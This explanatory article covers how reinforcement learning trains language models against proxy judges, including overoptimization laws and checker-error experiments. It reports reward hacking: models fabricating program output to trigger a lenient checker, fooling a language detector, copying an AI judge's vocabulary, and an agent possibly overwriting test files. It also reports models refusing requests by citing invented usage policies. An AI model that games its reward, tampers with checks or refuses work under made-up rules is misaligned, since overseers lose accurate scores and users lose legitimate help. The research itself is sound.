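# Training AI systems against a proxy for a judge who rules later

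## Why training uses a proxy for the final judge

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, use this method late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then steers the model towards responses that somebody would approve of.

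Developers often train an AI system on scores from one evaluator when they want the approval of another. A company that sells a coding agent, for example, wants software maintainers to accept the agent's changes, but it trains the agent on the results of automatic tests. The maintainers are the *final judge*, the evaluator whose verdict the developer cares about but who rules on few cases or only later. The tests are the *proxy judge*, the cheap and immediate evaluator whose scores supply the *reward*, the number that training is designed to raise.

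### How scores change the model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing responses. When a program can check the answers, the dominant approach is to compare several responses to the same prompt, according to *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026). The standard version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

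A training step begins with a prompt, say a mathematics problem. The policy writes a group of responses to it, and they differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The proxy judge gives each response a reward. The procedure then computes an "advantage" for each response, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, write as

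A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where r_i is the reward of response i and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the judge accepts three of them (reward 1) and rejects five (reward 0). The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The procedure adjusts the policy's parameters to make the accepted responses likelier and the rejected ones less likely, usually with a limit on how far one step can move the policy. The changed policy then answers the next batch of prompts. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

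GRPO's formula has no term for why a response scored well. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

The reward can also combine several measures. *K2-Horizon* (2026) subtracted penalties for faults, such as malformed calls to software tools, from the task score. In the version of the model trained on office-type knowledge work, the reward after penalties rose from 58.9 to 80.2 percent, while the task score alone rose from 69.3 to 80.3 percent. About half of the gain in reward therefore came from avoiding penalties rather than from doing the tasks better.

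### The cost and delay of final verdicts

Could the final judge simply do the scoring? The size of an ordinary research run makes this very hard. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models with a batch size of 1,024, eight responses per prompt and up to 1,200 steps. As an illustration, take 1,024 to be the number of scored responses per step. The run then needs 1,024 × 1,200 = 1,228,800 verdicts. At ten minutes each, people would have to work 204,800 hours, or about a hundred working years. (If 1,024 counts prompts, all of these figures are eight times larger.)

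The real run took about 120 hours. To keep up with it, some 1,700 people would have to judge around the clock.

Hiring more judges solves only part of the problem, because training steps happen in sequence. Each batch of responses comes from the policy as updated on the previous batch, so a verdict on a much older response applies to a model that has since changed. The run averaged six minutes per step. If each step had to wait a week for its verdicts, 1,200 steps would take 23 years, however many judges the developer employed.

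Proxy judges can require substantial computing power. Liu and colleagues used four servers with eight graphics processors each to train the policy, and another four to run the reasoning models that scored it. But a developer can get scores within minutes by buying more processors, which is seldom possible with a maintainer's or a regulator's opinion.

### Learned reward models and AI feedback

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the use of a stand-in for human opinion to work on translation and summarization in the 2010s, when researchers rewarded systems for how much their words overlapped with a reference text. Some systems produced text that scored well but was not fluent.

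Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the reward from people instead. They considered direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices. It assigned each clip a total reward R, and the authors assumed that

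P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

People are equally likely to prefer either of two clips with the same total predicted reward, and they prefer a clip whose total is higher by 2 about 88 percent of the time. The policy trained on the network's predictions while people kept comparing new clips, so they judged less than 1 percent of the system's interactions and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task.

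Those judgments took three to five seconds each. At four seconds each, the 1.2 million verdicts in the illustration would still take more than 1,300 hours, and few people would want to judge the quality of a legal memo that quickly.

Language-model developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, then replaced part of the human feedback with a language model's judgments. They showed the model two responses to a harmful prompt, together with a written principle, and asked which response was better by that principle. They trained a reward model on these answers, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning on its scores. No person labelled any response as harmful. People instead wrote roughly ten principles, whereas earlier systems typically used tens of thousands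 of human labels. As Bai and colleagues observe, the reward in the older method already came from a model rather than from a person watching. Crowdworkers still compared the finished assistants, so people remained the final judges in that experiment.

Developers in 2026 combine these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, its developers replaced the older type of reward model, which outputs a single number, with a language model that reasons its way to a score using a *rubric*, a list of grading criteria. They report needing only a small set of human annotations. The same network writes and judges the responses, and training improves it at both, so the proxy judge changes during the run. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined checkable rewards with a rubric that the model applied to its own outputs.

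Learned reward models are still in use. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes one that was trained on ranking data and used alongside automatic checks. In coding, developers score outputs mostly by running programs, and they do so on a very large scale. The system in the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) keeps tens of thousands of sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) open at once. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers still help to improve its models by selecting preferred responses.

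### Three pairs of judges

Three pairings of proxy and final judge recur in the research.

An *AI rater* is a language model or learned reward model that scores responses in place of a human rater. Both can read the same text at the same time, so any disagreement between them comes mainly from how they judge it.

A test suite serves as a proxy for a software maintainer. The suite runs the new code and checks whether it behaves as the test authors expected. The maintainer, who has to work with the code afterwards, also cares whether it is readable, whether it repeats something the project already has, and whether it will break next year.

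A developer's internal audit stands in for a regulator or an outside tester. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models in-house, and it also brought in outside evaluators, whose input contributed to its risk findings and its decision to launch. An audit can act as a proxy without supplying the reward at every training step. Developers test several versions of a model along the way, and when they pick the version that does best or fix problems found in the audit, they are optimizing against the audit, only more slowly.

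Because verdicts from people and institutions are scarce, many experiments use a *gold judge*, a stronger model or a fuller set of tests that stands in for the final judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. With a gold judge, researchers can score thousands of responses and track how its scores diverge from the proxy's, but the results measure only agreement between machines, and a high score shouldn't be counted as human approval. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some of the trained models earned high scores from the gold judge by refusing requests and citing usage policies they had made up.

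### The gap

For a policy π, the *gap* is the proxy judge's average score minus the final judge's average score:

G(π) = E_π[S] − E_π[Y]

The gap between the proxy and the final judge is E_π[S − Y], where S is the proxy's score, Y is the final verdict, and E_π is the average over the responses that policy π produces. Both judges must use the same scale, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If a test suite passes 80 percent of an agent's changes and maintainers would accept 50 percent, the gap is 0.30. The gap depends on the policy as well as the two judges, so training can widen it without any change to the test suite, by raising the share of changes that pass the tests more than the share that maintainers would accept.

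A gap of zero is weaker evidence of a good proxy than it looks. Let p be the share of responses that the final judge would accept. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which the proxy accepts responses that the final judge would reject (*false positives*), and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects responses that the final judge would accept. For yes-or-no verdicts,

G = (1 − p)ρ⁺ − pρ⁻

When p is one half and both error rates are 20 percent, the errors cancel and the gap is zero, even though one proxy verdict in five is wrong. Conversely, a judge that scores every response 0.1 too high has a gap of 0.1 but does not harm GRPO, which removes the excess by subtracting the group mean. Training goes wrong when the proxy scores some responses in a group above others that the final judge would rate as highly or higher.

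Differences between the two verdicts have several sources, which imaginary intermediate verdicts help to separate. Let Y₀ be what the final judge would decide at the moment of scoring, on the evidence then available. Let Y₁ be what the same judge would decide with all the evidence that emerges later, but under the facts and standards that held at scoring. Then

G = E_π[S − Y₀] + E_π[Y₀ − Y₁] + E_π[Y₁ − Y]

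Suppose an agent writes changes to a software library, and all of them pass the tests. A maintainer would reject one immediately because it duplicates an existing function. This difference belongs to S − Y₀ because it comes from having another evaluator. Another change looks fine to the maintainer until three months of use reveal that it fails on very large files. This difference belongs to Y₀ − Y₁ because the evidence was missing at the time of scoring. A third change is sound, but the project drops the operating system it was meant for before the review takes place. This difference belongs to Y₁ − Y because facts or standards have changed.

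A developer can use a more capable AI rater, which may judge today's evidence more like the maintainer would and may even forecast some later failures. But the rater cannot observe three months of use in advance, and it may be impossible for anyone to forecast a regulator's future rule change at the time of training.

Final judges also disagree among themselves, and this noise is separate from the gap between the proxy and the judges. Gehrmann cites 73 percent agreement between human raters on whether a source article supports a summary. If raters departed from a common answer independently and at the same rate, a proxy that always gave that answer would still contradict an individual rater about 16 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. Averaging over many raters reduces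 the effect of random errors but does not remove a preference that the proxy has and the raters lack.

Tampering is a different problem. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward the checker emits, and they list four places where errors enter: the reference answers, the settings and the step that extracts an answer from the response, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. With such access, a coding agent might overwrite the test files so that every test passes. This raises S without raising Y, so it enlarges the measured gap, but the score is no longer a judgment of the response. Better tests would help little if the agent could overwrite those too, so the developer has to prevent it from changing the files.

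## How optimizing the proxy's score opens a gap

A proxy judge can be right on average and still mislead a developer who keeps the responses it scores highest. A response can score high because it is good or because the proxy overrated it, so the developer ends up keeping both kinds.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose the proxy gives a response the score S = Y + e, where Y is the final judge's score and e is the proxy's error. Suppose also that Y and e are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over all responses, S − Y is zero, so there is no gap. Now suppose the policy writes 100 responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest S. This procedure, called *best-of-n* sampling, does not change the model's parameters, but like training, it shifts the output towards responses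 the proxy scores highly.

Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.508, so the winner's S averages 2.508 × 1.414 ≈ 3.55.

Part of that 3.55 is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the part that is not. For independent normal variables with mean zero,

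E[Y | S = s] = s × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e))

Quality and error have equal variance here, so on average half of any score is quality, and the winner's Y averages 1.77. The gap has grown from zero to 1.77 even though the proxy hasn't changed.

If the error has a standard deviation of 2, S has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and standard deviation 2.236. The winner's S now averages 2.508 × 2.236 ≈ 5.61, but only a fifth of that comes from quality, so Y averages 1.12. The winner under the worse proxy therefore scores higher on average, even though it is a worse response.

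| Responses | S (error SD 1) | Y (error SD 1) | S (error SD 2) | Y (error SD 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

Extra responses bring less and less. The average maximum of n standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. (All logarithms here are natural.)

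Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes it in systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. Suppose every proposed change makes the system worse by c, and the test has normal noise with standard deviation c. The noise averages zero over all proposals, but the system accepts only changes that test as improvements, and among those the noise averages 1.53c. On average, an accepted change therefore appears to improve the system by 0.53c when it actually makes the system worse by c.

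This effect can be sizeable in ordinary work. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how much a developer would seem to gain by testing several equally good prompts and keeping the best. The median apparent gain was 2.6 points with nine prompts and 100 questions, and 6.2 points with twenty prompts and 50 questions from a mathematics benchmark. Using more questions reduces this random noise, but not a judge's consistent biases.

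### Why the final score can fall

In the table, Y lags behind S but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal error can slow Y's rise but can't reverse it. Yet researchers have seen the final score fall, including when people were the final judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing them to different degrees against the same reward model, and had labelers compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with stronger optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

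People often cite *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for such cases: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies both when the final score lags behind the proxy's and when it falls, although the two can have different causes.

One reason the judge's score can fall is that optimization produces responses unlike those used to fit the proxy. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The summarization reward model was also biased toward length. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of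 the time.

The summarization researchers also tested an older proxy, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference text. It agreed with labelers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only to imitate human examples. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50 percent, no better than chance. A developer who measured ROUGE's accuracy before training would have overestimated its accuracy afterwards.

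Extreme errors are another possible cause. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a developer who accepts only responses with S above some threshold and keeps raising the threshold. They prove that the average Y of the accepted responses ends up back at the average for unselected responses under these conditions:

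- The error is independent of Y, and Y has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible.
- Y has a much thinner tail than the error: for some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(Y > t) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, a very high S nearly always comes from an extreme error, and because the error is independent of quality, the response is of ordinary quality. Moderate selection can still help, so the final score may rise at first and then fall back. It cannot fall below its starting level as long as the error is independent of Y, because a good response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a bad one.

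Independent error with thin tails has the opposite result. If P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal error, and Y has a finite mean but no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average Y without limit.

Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality, Y, is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when Y lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error has thin tails and averages zero at every level of quality, but selecting for extreme scores gains no quality. To score at least 6 without error, a response needs a Y of 6 or more, which happens about once in a billion draws. A response of average quality needs an error of at least 6, or three standard deviations, which happens in about one in 700 such responses.

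Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found mostly bell-shaped scores, which suggests thin-tailed errors. They therefore suspect that the declines in earlier experiments came from dependence between error and quality. A feature that earns a response an undeserved score, such as padding, may also make the response worse. A judge with a fixed scale, such as pass or fail, cannot make heavy-tailed errors, but its errors can still depend on quality.

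### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold judge to measure the rise and fall precisely. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

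To measure the amount of optimization, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the optimized policy π from the starting policy π₀:

KL = E_π[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

For each response the new policy writes, the KL divergence takes the ratio of the new policy's probability of writing it to the old policy's, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over responses. Identical policies have a KL of zero. If the new policy dropped responses that made up half of the old policy's probability and doubled the probability of the rest, the KL would be log 2 ≈ 0.69. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for n = 100 and about 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this formula as an upper bound, so the true divergence can be smaller.

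With d = √KL, the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. A square root is a natural scale because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), while the KL of best-of-n grows roughly as log n. The gain from selection is therefore roughly proportional to d, with α as the rate. The β term bends the curve down, which they attribute mostly to responses that fall outside the range of the reward model's training data.

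For best-of-n, the score αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is 2.5, at d = 5. At d = 10 the score is back to zero, and beyond that the selected responses are worse than random ones from the starting policy. With these constants a developer would hardly reach the peak by sampling, since d = 5 means a KL of 25 and about 200 billion responses per prompt. With 60,000 responses, d is 3.16 and the score is already 2.16.

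For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5 and the score is about 1.8. Constants from one law cannot be used in the other. For example, α = 1 and β = 0.1 would put the reinforcement-learning peak at d ≈ 8,100. The formula's slope is also infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near that point.

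Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and so gained less than the smaller policy, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

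These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

### How far the curves can be trusted

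The gold judge was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. The 2020 summarization experiment supports the rise and fall with human judges, but does not establish these formulas.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain and the same decline. A policy can change in ways that raise the KL without affecting either judge's score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead. KL can be misleading even within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8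 billion parameters at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

With heavy-tailed scores, a low KL does not limit the average proxy score. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average proxy score as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the new policy gives responses that score above t a total probability of c/t. These rare responses add at least about c to the average score. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(S > t)), which goes to zero as t grows for a heavy-tailed S, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

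More recent experiments support the general picture and add detail. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. In their model, a policy with a KL of at most K can gain no more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that stays close to its start cannot select very hard, and a policy that has seen few comparisons has little to go on when it selects. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, more optimization cannot raise the limit, and the developer risks overoptimization.

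Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Increasing the comparisons five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, so the peak score rises modestly. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

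*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings, but only for the very beginning of the curve. The researchers took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gradually gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. For small KL, they derive a gain of A√KL + B × KL, which has the same form as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues. A equals √2 × Cov(Y, S) divided by the standard deviation of S, where Y is the human rating and S is the proxy score. B depends on the quality of items far from the average proxy score, so two proxies that correlate equally well with human ratings can still produce different curves.

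The researchers estimated A and B on 30 percent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries, with one rater serving as the proxy for the others, the average error at a KL of 0.10 was 0.017, on an average gain of 0.215. Leaving out B raised the error to 0.031. But a KL of 0.10 is very gentle optimization, and even choosing the better of two responses usually produces a larger KL. A negative B means gains are slowing, but it does not predict whether or where the score will peak.

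*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which the true reward keeps improving, declines from the start, or declines first and then improves, rather than rising and then falling. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, show a similar decline at high KL.

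Sometimes the proxy score rises while the final score hardly changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### A legal model that stopped answering

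In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately produced a flat true reward by training against a proxy that ignores correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward was a weighted sum of the response's length and its numbers of citations and legal terms. The true reward, which they did not use in training, came from an answer key. It was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the response contained no answer in the required form.

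Over 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero, averaging 0.03 in the second half of training. The two were practically uncorrelated, so selecting for higher proxy reward did not raise the true reward.

Although the true reward stayed nearly flat, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent during training. The share of questions the model answered in the required form fell from 90 to 10.9 percent. The true reward changed little because a missing answer scores zero. Before training, the model got 50 percent of the questions right and 40 percent wrong, for an average true reward of +0.10. Afterwards, it got 7.2 percent right and 3.7 percent wrong, for an average of about +0.03. A client who needs an answer would judge the change much more harshly, so the choice of final score matters as well as the choice of proxy.

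Many responses probably lacked an answer because they ran out of space. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens, and by the second half of training responses averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and they suggest testing it again with a higher limit. They ran the experiment once, with a single model and a single set of reward weights. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, but that figure is based on about 35 answers and is compatible with guessing.

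## Which of the proxy's errors a model learns to exploit

In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the reward did not depend on correctness at all. Most automatic checkers take some account of correctness, and how their mistakes affect training depends on the kind of mistake. A checker that misjudges a fifth of all responses at random may do little harm, while one that consistently makes the same rare mistake can ruin a model.

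### Random and systematic errors

A checker can err by accepting a bad response (a *false positive*) or rejecting a good one (a *false negative*). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) also distinguishes random from systematic errors. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and *systematic* if its probability depends on something else about the question or response, such as the answer's format or the presence of a certain word. A model can learn to use or avoid a format or word, but it cannot influence a random error. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

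Random errors shrink the learning signal by a factor that is easy to derive. Let Y be 1 for a response the final judge would accept and 0 for any other. A good response passes the checker with probability 1 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate, and a bad one passes with probability ρ⁺, the false-positive rate. One formula covers both cases:

E[S | Y] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)Y

GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺. What remains is the difference in average reward between a good and a bad response:

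J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. If the checker accepts 20 percent of bad responses (ρ⁺ = 0.2) and rejects 10 percent of good ones (ρ⁻ = 0.1), a good response receives an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so 70 percent of the signal remains.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting difference in advantage as J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If half of the responses are good, σ hardly changes and the signal keeps about 70 percent of its error-free strength. If only one response in ten is good, the errors raise σ from 0.30 to 0.44 and the signal falls to about 47 percent. Random errors therefore slow learning most on hard questions, where few responses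 are good.

In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines where training ends. If J is positive, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share stays the same, and if J is negative, it grows until every response is bad. Errors that leave J positive only slow training, which takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. This result assumes unlimited training and a policy that sometimes gives a good response, since training cannot reinforce a response the policy never produces. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

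Real training runs end, so a model that learns more slowly finishes worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in these coding experiments, final accuracy was 20.8 percent without errors, but at J = 0.3 it was 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with about three tests each. With probability p, they reversed every test result for all the responses to a problem. This turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A. With p at 20 percent, which leaves 60 percent of the signal, the final score was within one point of the score after error-free training. At 30 percent it was two points lower, and from 40 percent it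 dropped substantially. These estimates are rough. At 20 percent, the true difference could plausibly be between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8.

J does not fully describe even these errors. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10 percent of whole groups, the best score was 0.891, compared with 0.900 without errors. When they reversed 10 percent of individual responses, J was the same but the best score fell to 0.864, a figure based on only two runs. Reversing individual responses scrambles the ranking within many groups, while reversing whole groups flips the ranking in only 10 percent of them.

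Models also differ in how much checker error they can tolerate. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent when the checker made no errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when verdicts were reversed on 30 percent of questions, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

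Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so mistakes in opposite directions tended to cancel out. They note that this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted the test results, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward kept rising.

Real checkers have blind spots, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a way to find them in mathematics without asking anyone for a ruling. It rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection is certain to be a false negative. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these rewrites. One also accepted slightly wrong answers whenever the correct answer was a large number. A checker with fixed rules makes the same mistake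 every time it is given the same response.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a checker to see how they would affect training. They used long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can compute the exact answer and so serve as the gold judge. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four responses per question. The models began with about 20 percent of answers right, and the researchers chose the difficulty so that training with an error-free checker would raise this to about 90 percent.

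They then tested the trained models on 500 further questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right.

| Checker's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
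| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed the rise in accuracy, which still ended near the level of error-free training. The exception was OLMo, which ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random. Models learned to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the program that identified the language. Accuracy still improved, but later.

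When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then plateaued. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost all the responses in a group then got the same reward, so their advantages were zero and training gave the model no signal to become more exact.

The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote out a program and made up the program's output. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637. The checker accepted such responses, so training replaced a working method with this one, and accuracy collapsed.

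Egashira and colleagues found the same outcomes in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the outcome depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never triggered that error and learned almost as if the checker were perfect.

### Why the initial error rate misleads

A developer who measured J before training would have worried about the wrong checker. When the checker accepts half of all wrong answers at random, J is 0.5, and Qwen lost 3.4 points with such a checker. A checker that errs only on a rare word has a J close to 1 before training, but that error can destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. Once every response contains the word, ρ⁺ is 1 and J is zero. The error rate depends partly on the policy, so a measurement taken before training can be out of date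 within 50 steps.

Egashira and colleagues proposed a second measurement, *conditional advantage*, which compares responses that contain a trigger with the rest:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over responses y that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage the response would get from a perfect checker. In the earlier example of eight responses, the three right ones have an advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones have −0.77. Suppose four of the eight contain a certain phrase. If three of those four are right, C is (3 × 1.29 − 0.77)/4 ≈ +0.78, and if only one is right, it is about −0.26. A positive C means the phrase tends to accompany correct work.

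To test the idea, the researchers took about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5 to 15 percent of its responses. For each one, they trained the model with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse. Phrases with a positive C led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct work. Rare phrases with a negative C usually disappeared from the model's responses and did no harm.

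Two phrases show how much the starting frequency matters. "Let me verify" had a C of −0.14 and appeared in 5.9 percent of initial responses. The model stopped using it and ended with 89 percent of answers right. "Reason step by" had almost the same C, −0.13, but appeared in 12.8 percent of initial responses. It comes from the instructions in the prompt, which the model ended up repeating over and over, with 2 percent of answers right.

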